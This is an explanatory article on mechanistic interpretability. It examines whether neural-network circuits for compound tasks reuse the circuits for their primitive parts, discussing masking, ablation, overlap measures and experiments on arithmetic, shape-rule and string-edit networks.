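# Are circuits for compound tasks built from the circuits of their parts?

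## What it would mean for a compound circuit to be built from parts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layers before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance which units will do what. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which parts of a trained network do which job by examining the network's internals.

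Most of this research has studied one task at a time, but many tasks are combinations of others. For example, a network that edits strings of symbols can learn to reverse a string, turning A B C into C B A, and to shift it, moving the first symbol to the end to turn A B C into B C A. Often it can also do one after the other. Reversing and shifting are *primitive tasks*, or single operations. Reversing and then shifting is a *compound task*, which needs two or more primitive tasks, either in sequence or jointly. Judging whether one shape in a picture lies inside another and also touches it is a joint compound task, since neither judgement has to be made first.

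The question is whether the part of the network that does the compound task consists of the parts that do the primitive ones. The answer affects how much work it takes to understand compound tasks. Ten primitive operations make a hundred ordered pairs and a thousand chains of three. If networks build compound behaviour from reusable parts, a researcher who understands the ten parts has a head start on all of these combinations; otherwise, each one has to be worked out from scratch.

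### Circuits, masks and ablation

A *circuit* is a small subset of a network's units or connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task after an experimenter has disabled the rest. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much-cited example in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model fills in "Mary". To do this, it relies mainly on 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Counting each head separately at each position, the circuit uses 1.1% of the total.

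Other researchers treat single units, single weights, or the connections between components as the elements of a circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small. Whatever the elements are, a circuit can be recorded as a *mask*, which is a list with a one for each element in the circuit and a zero for each element outside it. Circuits can then be compared using simple operations on their masks. For instance, the mask of the *union circuit* of two circuits has a one wherever either of their masks has a one. A *primitive circuit* is the circuit for a primitive task, and a *compound circuit* is the one found for the compound task by a separate search that doesn't use the primitive circuits.

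To run a circuit on its own, the experimenter has to disable, or *ablate*, everything outside it. Each activation *a* becomes *m·a + (1 − m)·r*, where *m* is the unit's entry in the mask and *r* is a replacement value. The simplest choice is *r* = 0, called zero ablation. Suppose a unit's activation stays near 5 and only its small variations carry information about the task. Later layers are adapted to a value near 5, so a sudden zero disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation sets *r* to the unit's average instead, which removes the variation and keeps the constant. Wang and colleagues preferred it after zero ablation gave them noisy results. They took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the clue to the right name. A variant fills in the activations from a slightly altered input, such as "The key on the cabinet"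 in place of "The keys on the cabinet". *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that the verdict on a circuit depends on the ablation, and that a different one can even reverse the ranking of the methods that found the circuits.

That verdict is usually a number for *faithfulness*, which is how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the Mary-and-John case, the full model scores the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, in the raw scores from which it computes probabilities. The circuit alone comes within 0.46 of that difference, which makes it 87% faithful. Faithfulness is the minimum requirement, and Wang and colleagues add two further criteria. A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing superfluous, and *complete* if it contains everything the network uses for the task.

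Completeness is harder to achieve than faithfulness. If a network has two identical circuits in parallel, whose results meet in an OR, either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but neither is complete. Something close to this happens in practice. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that write the name, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. This complicates the study of compound tasks, because two searches may find different redundant routes, and the resulting circuits will look unrelated even though the routes are interchangeable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that structurally different circuits for one task can do the same computation. High faithfulness also doesn't settle which candidate circuit is right. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness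 even when both have the same size and come from the same method.

### How researchers find circuits

A network of just 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so nobody can try them all. Two families of methods get round this.

One learns the mask by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains the network in the first place. The experimenter freezes the weights and gives each element a dial *s* that can stand anywhere between "remove" and "keep". Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, pass each dial through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then minimise

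mismatch with the full network + λ · Σ σ(β·*s*).

The sum is the size of the mask, and λ is the penalty for keeping a unit. The experimenter raises β during training, which steepens the S-shaped curve until every mask value is practically 0 or 1. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had earlier used a similar method on individual weights. They started with a 0.9 probability of keeping each weight and sampled random binary masks during training.

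A circuit's size depends partly on the penalty λ, which the experimenter chooses. For the task of copying a string, Mondorf and colleagues got a circuit with 2% of the activations and a faithfulness of 0.23 at a high penalty, and one with 30% of the activations and a faithfulness of 0.999 at a low penalty. The choice of λ therefore affects every measure of overlap, because those measures depend directly on circuit size.

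The other family scores connections by *attribution*. The slow but reliable way to test whether a connection matters is to replace its activation with the one from an altered input, run the network again, and measure how much the output changes. Attribution estimates this effect by multiplying the change in activation, *z′ − z*, by the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error responds to small changes at that point. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every connection, and the experimenter keeps the connections with the largest scores. The estimate goes wrong where the gradient is flat at the starting point and steep further along. EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna and colleagues, therefore averages the gradient over several points between the altered input and the original one; five were enough in their experiments. This is still an approximation, and *When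 Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists several known ways such estimates fail.

The two families should err in different ways when circuits are redundant, as in the earlier example of parallel circuits joined by an OR. Training a mask penalizes every unit kept, which favors keeping one circuit and dropping the other. Attribution scores each connection with all the others in place. Removing any one connection then changes nothing, so both circuits may get low scores.

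### Four possible answers

Suppose, then, that a researcher has a faithful circuit for each primitive task and one for the compound task. How might they relate?

The simplest possibility is that the compound circuit is exactly the union of the primitive circuits. Everything the network needs for reversing and then shifting would then already be in the circuit for reversing or the circuit for shifting.

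The network may instead reuse the primitive circuits and add connecting parts, units that pass the result of one step to the next or determine which step comes first. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked for such parts in networks trained to take the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*. Others nested one rule inside another. They called a unit a bridge node if it belonged to the circuit for a nested proof but to none of the single-rule circuits. In one network, ablating the bridge nodes for "(*p* and *q*) and *r*" cut accuracy on that proof from 0.995 to 0.405 and did not affect accuracy on the single-rule proofs. For "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" in the same network, accuracy fell only from 1.000 to 0.930, and in some of the other networks they tried, accuracy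 on several nested proofs did not fall at all. So a unit outside the primitive circuits may be an essential connector or may be unnecessary, and the only way to find out is to ablate it.

A third possibility is a *direct solution*, which computes the compound answer from the input without computing the *intermediate result*, the output of the first step that the second step would need. For example, a network that has to add 3 and then add 4 can add 7 instead. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes a visual example, in which a network could store a single template for "inside and touching" without detecting the two properties separately.

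Finally, one general circuit might serve all the tasks. The primitive and compound circuits would then overlap heavily, but so would the circuits for unrelated tasks. Results from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, make this plausible. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, using whole attention heads and blocks of units as the elements. With EAP-IG scores, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. When they used single units as the elements, the circuits became much more task-specific.

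Mixtures are possible too. A network might reuse one step but learn a shortcut for the other, or compose some pairs of operations and memorise others.

### Six tests

To illustrate the measures, suppose a network has 100 units. Two primitive circuits have 20 and 25 units and share 10, so their union has 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 units. A separate search finds a compound circuit of 40 units, 30 of which are in the union.

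*Overlap above chance.* The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, or IoU: the number of elements two circuits share, divided by the number that belong to either. Here that is 30/(40 + 35 − 30) = 30/45, or 0.67. The figure means little until one knows what chance would give. Suppose one circuit contains a fraction *p* of the network and the other a fraction *q*, and suppose they have nothing to do with each other. A given unit then belongs to both with probability *pq*, and to at least one with probability *p + q − pq*. The expected IoU is therefore about

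*pq / (p + q − pq)*.

With *p* = 0.40 and *q* = 0.35, the expected IoU is 0.14/0.61, or about 0.23, so the observed 0.67 is well above chance. The expected IoU rises with circuit size. For two unrelated circuits, it is 0.05 if each holds a tenth of the network and 0.33 if each holds half.

Even this baseline is too easy to beat, because it treats all units as equally likely to appear in a circuit. Sheng and Fu compared connections across two versions of a network and found an overlap of 0.163. This looked better than chance against uniform random draws, which gave 0.126, but not against draws that favoured high-scoring connections, which gave 0.155. Units near the input and output are likely to inflate overlap in this way, since almost any task has to use them. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the first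 and last layers than in between.

*Coverage* is the fraction of the compound circuit that lies inside the union, here 30/40 = 0.75. Unlike IoU, it doesn't penalise a compound circuit for leaving out units in the union. The 10 units outside the union are candidates for connecting parts. Sheng and Fu's bridge fraction is one minus coverage. Chance coverage equals the share of the network that the union takes up, 0.35 in the example, and can approach 1 for big circuits. In one of Sheng and Fu's training conditions, the compound circuits held 77% of all units, and only about 5% of those units lay outside the single-rule circuits. That small fraction need not indicate reuse. If the single-rule circuits were as large and scattered at random, two of them would together take up 1 − 0.23², or about 95%, of the network, leaving about 5% of the compound circuit's units outside by chance.

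*Sufficiency.* The experimenter ablates everything outside the union circuit and checks whether the circuit still solves the compound task. This is a stronger test than either count because it measures what the units do, but it needs controls. In one of Sheng and Fu's networks, the union of the right single-rule circuits preserved 93% of the correct predictions on nested proofs, while random sets of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, preserved 30%. A union of the wrong single-rule circuits preserved 77%. So about three quarters of the gain over random units came from machinery that the wrong circuits also contain, perhaps whatever handles the common format of the proofs. A large enough union could also pass because it happens to contain a direct solution to the compound task.

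If the network has separate parts, ablating one should harm only its own step. Lepori and colleagues make this precise for joint tasks. They show a network four pictures, three of which follow a rule such as "inside and touching", and it has to pick the one that doesn't. In some sets the odd picture breaks only the "inside" half of the rule, and in others only the "touching" half. A circuit for "inside", run alone, should do well on the first kind of set and badly on the second. The rest of the network, with that circuit ablated, should do badly on the first and well on the second.

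When the steps run in sequence, ablating either one ruins the final answer, so the test has to measure the damage on the primitive tasks or in the intermediate result. Shared units also complicate the test. In the worked example, ablating the whole 20-unit circuit would also remove 10 of the other circuit's 25 units, so a fair test ablates only the 10 units that belong to the smaller circuit alone.

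A network that composes two steps in sequence must store the result of the first step and use it in the second. Because a network can also carry information that doesn't affect its answer, an experimenter has to change the stored result to test whether the network uses it. For example, suppose certain activations hold the intermediate result 7 when a network computes (3 + 4) × 2 = 14. If the network uses that result, replacing those activations with the corresponding ones from a run on (5 + 4) × 2 should change the answer to 18. Replacing them with those from (5 + 2) × 2 should leave the answer at 14, because that sum is also 7. This second test guards against the possibility that the first one transplanted the input numbers instead of their sum.

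An account of the parts and how they join can be tested on compounds nobody has examined yet. Researchers would fix the account first, then predict what the circuit for a new combination will contain, or how well a circuit assembled by that recipe will perform. This is a better check than explaining a compound they have already studied, such as reversing-then-shifting, because they can always adjust an explanation until it fits. It also comes closest to why the question matters, since an account saves work only if it covers combinations that haven't been studied.

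In clean cases, the four answers lead to different results. In a joint task, two judgements that can be used separately replace the intermediate result.

| Test | Union of the parts | Parts plus connectors | Direct solution | One general circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap above chance | Yes | Yes | Mostly near input and output | Yes, with unrelated tasks too |
| Coverage | Close to 1 | Above chance, below 1 | Low | Close to 1 |
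| Sufficiency of the union | Yes | Only once the connectors are added | No | Yes, but the wrong parts also work |
| Selective damage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intermediate result in use | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Prediction | From the parts alone | From the parts and a rule for joining them | No | Not from the parts |

### Order and depth

Even without an experiment, there are two reasons to doubt that the circuit for a compound task could ever be just the union of the circuits for its parts.

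One thing missing from a union of primitive circuits is the order in which they are applied. Reversing A B C gives C B A, and shifting that gives B A C. Shifting first gives B C A, and reversing that gives A C B. Both compounds have the same primitive circuits and therefore the same union. But a fixed set of units with fixed weights gives only one output for a given input, so the union cannot return both B A C and A C B for A B C.

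A real input usually also contains instructions, which can specify the order. But then some units have to read the order and route the string accordingly. A circuit for a single operation doesn't need those units, so if the primitive circuits are minimal, the union will lack them. Mean ablation complicates this slightly, because Mondorf and colleagues take the replacement values from whichever circuit is named first. Their union of reverse and shift therefore differs a little from their union of shift and reverse. Still, it is hard to see how constant replacement values could pass the output of one operation to the other.

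The argument is weaker where even the primitive tasks require the network to parse a structured input. Sheng and Fu's proofs "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" and "(*p* or *q*) and *r*" use the same two single-rule circuits, but the formula shows which rule goes inside which, so a circuit that can parse formulas might handle both. Joint tasks have a version of the same problem. "Inside and touching" and "inside or touching" need the same two detectors, so something other than the detectors must combine their outputs into one answer.

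The other reason is depth. In a single forward pass, one run from input to output, information moves through the layers in one direction, so a unit that uses the result of the first step has to sit in a later layer than the units that produce it. Suppose a network has twelve layers, and that reversing and shifting, done alone, both take place in layers 1 to 6. To shift a reversed string, the network needs shifting machinery in layers 7 to 12. It can't reuse the circuit for plain shifting, because those units have already run by the time the reversed string is available.

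If a network reverses in its early layers and shifts in its late ones, that arrangement works for reversing and then shifting, but not for the opposite order. With one copy of each operation, a single pass can handle at most one of the two orders. A network that does both needs a second copy of at least one of the operations, or a direct solution for at least one of the orders.

Networks can learn a second copy of a circuit even when they could reuse the first. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on two separate additions, *a + b* and *c + d*. A plain layered network cannot use one adder for both sums in the same pass, so they had the networks handle each pair in a separate pass, where sharing was possible. The networks still learned two adders. With the weights for the first sum removed, they got the second sum right 94% of the time.

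The depth argument applies to a single pass. A language model that writes its answer word by word makes a new pass for each word, so if it writes down the intermediate result, a later pass can take that result as input and use the same circuit again.

Within a single pass, though, duplicate circuits can make the counting tests misleading. The search on plain shifting may find an early copy of the shifting circuit while the compound task uses a later one. Overlap and coverage will then be low even if the network reverses the string, holds the result, and shifts it, as the compositional account says. Low coverage alone is therefore weak evidence for a direct solution, and the deciding test is whether the network computes the reversed string as an intermediate result.

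## Networks trained only on a compound rule

The problems of order and depth arise when one step needs the output of another. The first experiments on compound circuits avoided them by using tasks whose parts can run in parallel. These experiments grew out of a simpler question. In 2020, Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network that has learned two operations keeps them in separate weights.

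### Addition, multiplication and "jump twice"

The network received two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and had to give the last two digits of the result. Once it was almost perfect, the researchers froze its weights and trained one mask on additions alone and another on multiplications alone to find the circuit for each operation. In a plain layered network, each circuit scored 100% on its own operation, while the addition circuit scored 0% on multiplication and the multiplication circuit scored 1% on addition. With the addition mask in place, the network tended to add even when the signal called for multiplying.

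So each operation has a circuit that can do it alone, but the circuits might not be separate, since they could share most of their weights. To check, the team removed each circuit and tested the rest of the network.

| Circuit removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication | 20% | 17% |

Removing the addition circuit mostly damaged addition, but removing the multiplication circuit ruined both operations. One likely reason is that the multiplication circuit had 3.8 times as many weights. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input step by step, removing either circuit left accuracy at 6% or less on both operations.

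Csordás and colleagues had found that a network given two additions learns two adders, and they next looked for a similar lack of reuse in compound data. They used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network has to translate into JUMP JUMP. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, froze the weights, and then learned a mask from data in which "jump" occurs alone but never with words like "twice". The full network could handle "jump twice", but the masked one did much worse on such combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output weights for JUMP. On five types of problem from a school mathematics dataset, masks learned from easy problems also lost accuracy on hard ones that follow the same rules. The team concluded that the networks use special weights for particular combinations and that their solutions are not compositional.

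The result counts against a pure union of parts, but parts joined by connecting weights could also produce it. Learning a mask removes any weight that the examples don't use. Even a network with a reusable "twice" circuit would need some weights to carry "jump" into it, and learning a mask without that combination can remove them. The masked networks also did better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the reduced data, so some of the weights they kept were useful for combinations left out of mask training.

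### How to look for half a rule

Csordás and colleagues divided their data by vocabulary and difficulty, and neither division isolates an operation. Lepori and colleagues pointed out, for instance, that Csordás and colleagues never searched for a circuit for "repeat". A mask can fail to carry over from easy problems to hard ones even if the network has a separate circuit for every operation involved. Lepori and colleagues therefore asked whether an experimenter can find the parts of a compound rule inside a network that has learned that one rule.

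In the odd-one-out puzzles, three of four pictures follow the rule "inside and touching" and the fourth breaks one or both halves of it. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and its answer is the picture whose list is least similar to the others. It is trained only on the compound rule, never on "inside" or "touching" alone.

After training, the team froze the weights and learned a mask for "inside" with *continuous sparsification*, a method that Mondorf and colleagues later applied to strings. They learned the mask on new puzzles in which three pictures had one shape inside another, whether or not the shapes touched, and the fourth had no shape inside another.

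They then ran the selective-damage test with two sets of puzzles. In the "inside" set, the odd picture broke only the inside half of the rule, and in the "touching" set it broke only the touching half. They tried both sets on the circuit alone and then on the network with the circuit removed.

Accuracy on the "inside" set minus accuracy on the "touching" set is the key measure, because it should differ between a network with separate circuits and one with an entangled solution, such as a single template for the whole rule.

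| What runs | Separate circuits | Entangled solution |
|---|---|---|
| The "inside" circuit alone | Positive difference | No difference |
| The network without that circuit | Negative difference | No difference |

Suppose the circuit alone scores 95% on the "inside" set and 30% on the "touching" set, and the rest of the network scores 35% and 90%. Subtracting the "touching" score from the "inside" score gives +65 points for the circuit and −55 for the rest of the network. Guessing gives 25%, and the team counted any lower score as 25% to keep scores below chance from creating a difference.

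They did the same for "touching", and added a third condition, the number of shapes in the picture. Pairing the three conditions gives three compound rules: Inside-Contact, Inside-Number and Number-Contact. The language tasks used sentences instead of pictures. One rule was "singular subject and singular verb". The sentence "The customers in front of the dancers is old" breaks the subject half of this rule because "customers" is plural. Another rule paired a pronoun such as "herself" with the noun it refers to. Both language rules also had plural versions.

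Two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, learned the picture rules. The team left out a third design, the vision transformer (ViT), because it never got above 46% on Inside-Contact, 54% on Inside-Number or 86% on Number-Contact. BERT-Small, a language model with four layers, learned the sentence rules. For each rule, the team trained three networks from different random starting points and learned three masks per condition in each network. One of the three ResNet50s for Inside-Contact reached only 75.9% on the rule itself, below the team's 90% minimum.

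### How strong the evidence for separate parts is

When the circuits were run alone, the first difference was positive and statistically significant in all 16 combinations of network type and condition, as the modular account predicts. The second difference, measured after the circuits were removed, was significant in only eight of the 16 (three of the four in language and five of the twelve in vision).

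A control experiment shows that the second difference matters more. Lepori and colleagues learned masks in the same way on untrained ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights, and still found circuits that did one half of a rule better than the other. A large random network contains so many subnetworks that some do this by chance. When run alone, circuits from trained ResNet50 networks didn't differ significantly from those from random ones in any of the six conditions.

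The removal results separated trained from untrained networks more often. They did so for all four language conditions, both halves of Inside-Number and the "contact" half of Number-Contact, but not for the "number" half of Number-Contact or either half of Inside-Contact. Inside-Contact ("inside and touching"), which the paper uses to explain its idea, therefore has the weakest evidence of the vision rules.

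The control was also somewhat lenient, because the team tuned the mask search on the trained networks and reused those settings for the untrained ones. For each trained network and condition, they tried up to 24 settings and kept the one that found the circuit whose removal caused the most selective damage on a validation set. That is a reasonable way to find out whether any separable circuit exists, but it gave the trained networks an advantage in the comparison.

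Number-Contact gave the clearest mixed result. In ResNet50, removing the "contact" circuit caused selective damage, but removing the "number" circuit did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network detects contact in a small, modular circuit and spreads the counting of shapes more widely. Their weight counts only partly fit this explanation. In two of the three networks, the "contact" circuit took up 31% to 42% of the weights they searched, while the "number" circuit took up less than 3%. A network with spare copies of its number detector would give the same result, since one small copy could do the task alone and the others could replace it after removal.

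The team also measured overlap layer by layer in one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number. Three searches for the "inside" circuit found nearly the same weights, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer. Three searches for the "number" circuit agreed much less, with IoUs between 0.13 and 0.52. The IoU between the "inside" and "number" circuits was at most 0.12 in the convolutional layers, which do most of the image processing, and higher in the final layers. The two circuits held about 27% and 15% of the weights searched. By the chance formula, unrelated circuits of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11, roughly the overlap seen in the convolutional layers.

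A mask can select an ability as well as reveal one, so the examples used to learn the mask matter. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small network to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects. When such a phrase described an indirect object, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", the network translated 47.0% of sentences correctly. Kumon and Yanaka found a circuit in the network that translated 91.4% correctly, but they had learned the mask from examples of the new sentence type, which were absent from the network's training data. When they erased information about grammatical structure from the circuit's activations, accuracy fell to almost zero in most cases, but further tests indicated that the circuit also relied on a method that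 doesn't use that structure. A circuit that handles new combinations well may therefore not be composing anything.

### What pretraining changes

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiments with BERT-Small networks that started from weights trained on ordinary text. The circuits in these networks showed selective damage more reliably than those in networks trained from scratch. Two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn the singular pronoun rule, with 65.5% and 63.5% accuracy, so the comparison for that rule depends mostly on one network.

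Pretraining had no clear benefit for ResNet50. The model was pretrained to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, such as flipped or recoloured ones, using pictures from the same puzzles it would later have to solve. Tracking whether a noun is singular often helps a language model predict ordinary text, but ResNet50's pretraining included no comparable training on shapes inside other shapes. The difference between the language and vision results may therefore come from the pretraining data, and it doesn't establish that pretraining separates parts in language but not in vision.

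### Failures that depend on what one removes

A network may have separate parts even when a removal test fails to find them, because the parts may not line up with individual weights or units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied networks trained on 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. They compared two tasks that have nothing in common. The first is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the second is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, they looked for one set of units whose removal would harm only the first task and another whose removal would harm only the second. Their score for this double dissociation was 0.00.

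They then removed directions instead of units. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many units, so erasing it does not switch off any single unit. The score rose to 0.47. In a second type of network, which uses a different activation function, removing units already gave 0.59. Lepori and colleagues removed individual weights, so some of their entangled results could have the same explanation. But a search over all possible directions can find a separation in more ways than a search over units, so it needs a control with untrained networks at least as much as mask learning does.

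### Two conditions in parallel

Even the clean results cover only part of the question about compound tasks. "Inside" and "touching" form a joint task, so neither part uses the other's result. In a two-step question, by contrast, the answer to the first step is the subject of the second.

The puzzle format also spares the network some of the work of combining "inside" and "touching". If the network represents the two in different parts of its list of numbers, the three pictures that follow the rule get similar lists and the odd one gets a different list. A fixed comparison of the lists then gives the answer, so the network doesn't need a unit that computes "and". A positive result means that the parts exist, but it doesn't show how a network would connect them.

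Each network also learned only one compound rule, so Lepori and colleagues couldn't check whether the "inside" circuit in an Inside-Contact network would also serve Inside-Number. Their results don't contradict Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks fail to reuse circuits, because a network can keep the two halves of a rule apart and still learn each half again for the next rule.

### Circuits for intermediate values

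*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), a second study by the same team, came closer to tasks with intermediate results. It used transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models. A transformer alternates between attention blocks, made up of attention heads, and blocks that process each position in the text separately.

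In circuit probing, the experimenter first guesses a value that the network might compute on the way to its answer. The experimenter then learns a mask over one block so that the block's outputs form clusters, one for each possible value. To test the clusters, a simple classifier gets one example output per value and assigns each new output to the nearest example. Finally, the experimenter removes the circuit that the mask selected and checks what the network can no longer do.

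Their first network had a single layer and learned to compute the remainder of *a*² − *b*² after division by 113. It could square both numbers and subtract, or use the identity *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). In the attention block, circuit probing identified *a*² and −*b*² with 99% accuracy, but *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* with only 1%. Simply recognising the inputs can't explain the 99%, because it would give only about 50%. The numbers 4 and 109, for instance, both have squares that leave a remainder of 16, but the classifier sees an example of only one of them.

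Removing the *a*² circuit reduced accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. That alone is weak evidence, since the circuit held 53% of the weights searched. A better test was to replace the part of the activations that seemed to hold *a*² with the corresponding part from a run with a different *a*. In 98% of cases, the network then gave the answer for the new square. Swapping in *a* itself would have had the same effect, so the clustering result is needed to show that the network had already squared *a*. With further training, the network learned to compute *a*² faster than a fresh network did, and *a* + *b* more slowly, which also suggests that it already computed *a*².

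The second network was trained on two tasks that share a part. Its input was a task label and three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The first task needed the remainder of *a* after division by 29 and the remainder of *b* after division by 31. The second task needed the same remainder of *a* and the remainder of *c* after division by 23. If the network uses the same circuit for *a* in both tasks, removing that circuit should ruin both, while removing the circuit for *b* or *c* should ruin only the task that uses it.

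| Circuit removed | Accuracy on the first task | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, found on the first task | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| *a*, found on the second task | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| *b* | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| *c* | 48% | 4.8% |

The circuits for *b* and *c* were mostly distinct in one of the attention block's weight matrices and almost identical in the other, so the team removed weights only from the first. The results followed the predicted pattern, although performance also fell sharply on the tasks that should have survived.

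This network shares a circuit between its tasks, whereas Csordás and colleagues' network learned two adders. In their experiment, the two pairs of numbers arrived at different input units, and the two sums left through different output units. Here, *a* arrives in the same place for both tasks. Both results are consistent with Csordás and colleagues' earlier conclusion that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

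Results from GPT-2 small also give it some support. Lepori and colleagues found one circuit that tracks whether a verb's subject is singular and another that tracks whether the noun a pronoun refers to is singular. Both are in the attention block of layer 6 and do nearly the same job, but they overlap very little. Removing either circuit made the model worse at choosing the matching word, while removing random circuits of the same size did not.

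Circuit probing is also less likely to give misleading results than the usual method, which trains a classifier, or *probe*, to read a value from a network's activations. In a network that had learned *a*² + *b*, an ordinary probe could read *b*² with 100% accuracy, although the task doesn't need *b*². Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% that recognising the inputs would give. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a transformer had to find a given digit of a number *N* written in base *B*, with *D* specifying which digit. Probes could read the intermediate values of a step-by-step method, which made it plausible that the network used such a method. A search for a sparse circuit instead found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D* that joined only late in the network.

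### Which tests these experiments meet

| Test | Odd-one-out networks | Arithmetic transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap above chance | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coverage | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sufficiency of the union | Not tested | Not tested |
| Selective damage | Met in language, and in vision for some conditions | Met in part, with heavy side effects |
| Intermediate result in use | Does not apply | Met for *a*² − *b*² |
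| Prediction | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither study compared primitive circuits with a compound circuit, as the first three tests require. Lepori and colleagues came close when they pruned three Number-Contact networks down to the weights needed for the compound rule. They found much the same pattern of selective damage in these smaller networks as before, but didn't report how much of each smaller network the two primitive circuits covered. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports that cutting networks down to the union of the masks for as many as five rules selectively preserved accuracy on those rules. However, the rules were separate tasks, and the networks never had to apply several of them to one input. Testing the union on a compound task requires a network that has learned both the single operations and their combinations.

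## Circuits for ten string-edit operations

Mondorf and colleagues trained such a network on instructions to edit strings of symbols, where one instruction can contain others. The data come from PCFG SET, which Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues built to test how networks combine operations (*Compositionality decomposed*, 2019). PCFG stands for probabilistic context-free grammar, the set of random rules that generates the inputs. Six of the ten operations edit one string, and the other four take two strings separated by a comma.

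| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | A B C D | B C D A |
| append | A B , C D | A B C D |
| prepend | A B , C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | A B , C D | C D |
| remove_second | A B , C D | A B |

The input "echo remove_first D K , E F" is a compound task. Removing the first string leaves E F, and echoing that gives E F F. Hupkes and colleagues built strings of at most five symbols from an alphabet of 520 and never reused a string, which makes memorising answers a poor strategy. They also tuned the grammar so that the inputs are about as long and as deeply nested as English sentences.

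Mondorf and colleagues used a transformer with 58 million parameters, split into a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder. The encoder reads the whole instruction. The decoder then writes the answer one symbol at a time, using components called cross-attention to draw on the encoder's results. Because the decoder writes only the final answer, any intermediate string, such as one that has been reversed but not yet shifted, can exist only in the network's activations.

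After training on about 83,000 examples, the network answered 87.8% of the official test set correctly, compared with 92% for Hupkes and colleagues' transformer. To find circuits, the team then generated 20,000 examples for each operation. These include nested uses of the same operation, such as one remove_first inside another, but no mixtures of different operations.

### Learning a mask over activations

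The search method began as a way to shrink networks. In *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) trained a network's weights together with a mask that removed unneeded weights during training. Mondorf and colleagues froze the weights first, as Lepori and colleagues did, but masked activations rather than weights. Their network has 30 blocks (12 in the encoder and 18 in the decoder) with 512 outputs each, so the mask has 15,360 entries.

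Gradient descent can't adjust an on/off switch directly, because a small change either has no effect or flips it, so each unit has a dial *s* and a smooth mask value σ(β*s*). For the one-string operations, every dial starts at 0.05 and β rises from 1 to 200 over 500 rounds of training. The mask value therefore starts at 0.51, and the unit passes on roughly half its own activation and half the replacement value. If the dial stayed at 0.05, its mask value would be 0.67 halfway through training, when β is about 14, and 0.99995 at the end. If training moved the dial to −0.05, the mask value would end at 0.00005. Small adjustments early in training can decide whether a unit stays. At the end, the team sets the mask value to 1 for positive dials and 0 for negative ones.

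The mismatch term in the loss compares the probabilities that the masked network and the full network assign to each possible next symbol. Its target is the full network's prediction, not the correct answer, so a faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes as well. Each unit kept adds λ to the loss, so a unit stays in the circuit, roughly, if removing it would increase the mismatch by more than λ.

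The team's main experiments use mean ablation, with averages over examples of the operation in question and over all positions in the string.

The team tried five values of λ on copy and repeat:

| λ | Copy: faithfulness | Copy: units kept | Repeat: faithfulness | Repeat: units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.228 | 2.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.833 | 10.5% | 0.734 | 13.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.943 | 13.3% | 0.951 | 19.9% |
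| 0.00001 | 0.992 | 16.2% | 0.982 | 32.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 29.8% | 0.994 | 64.8% |

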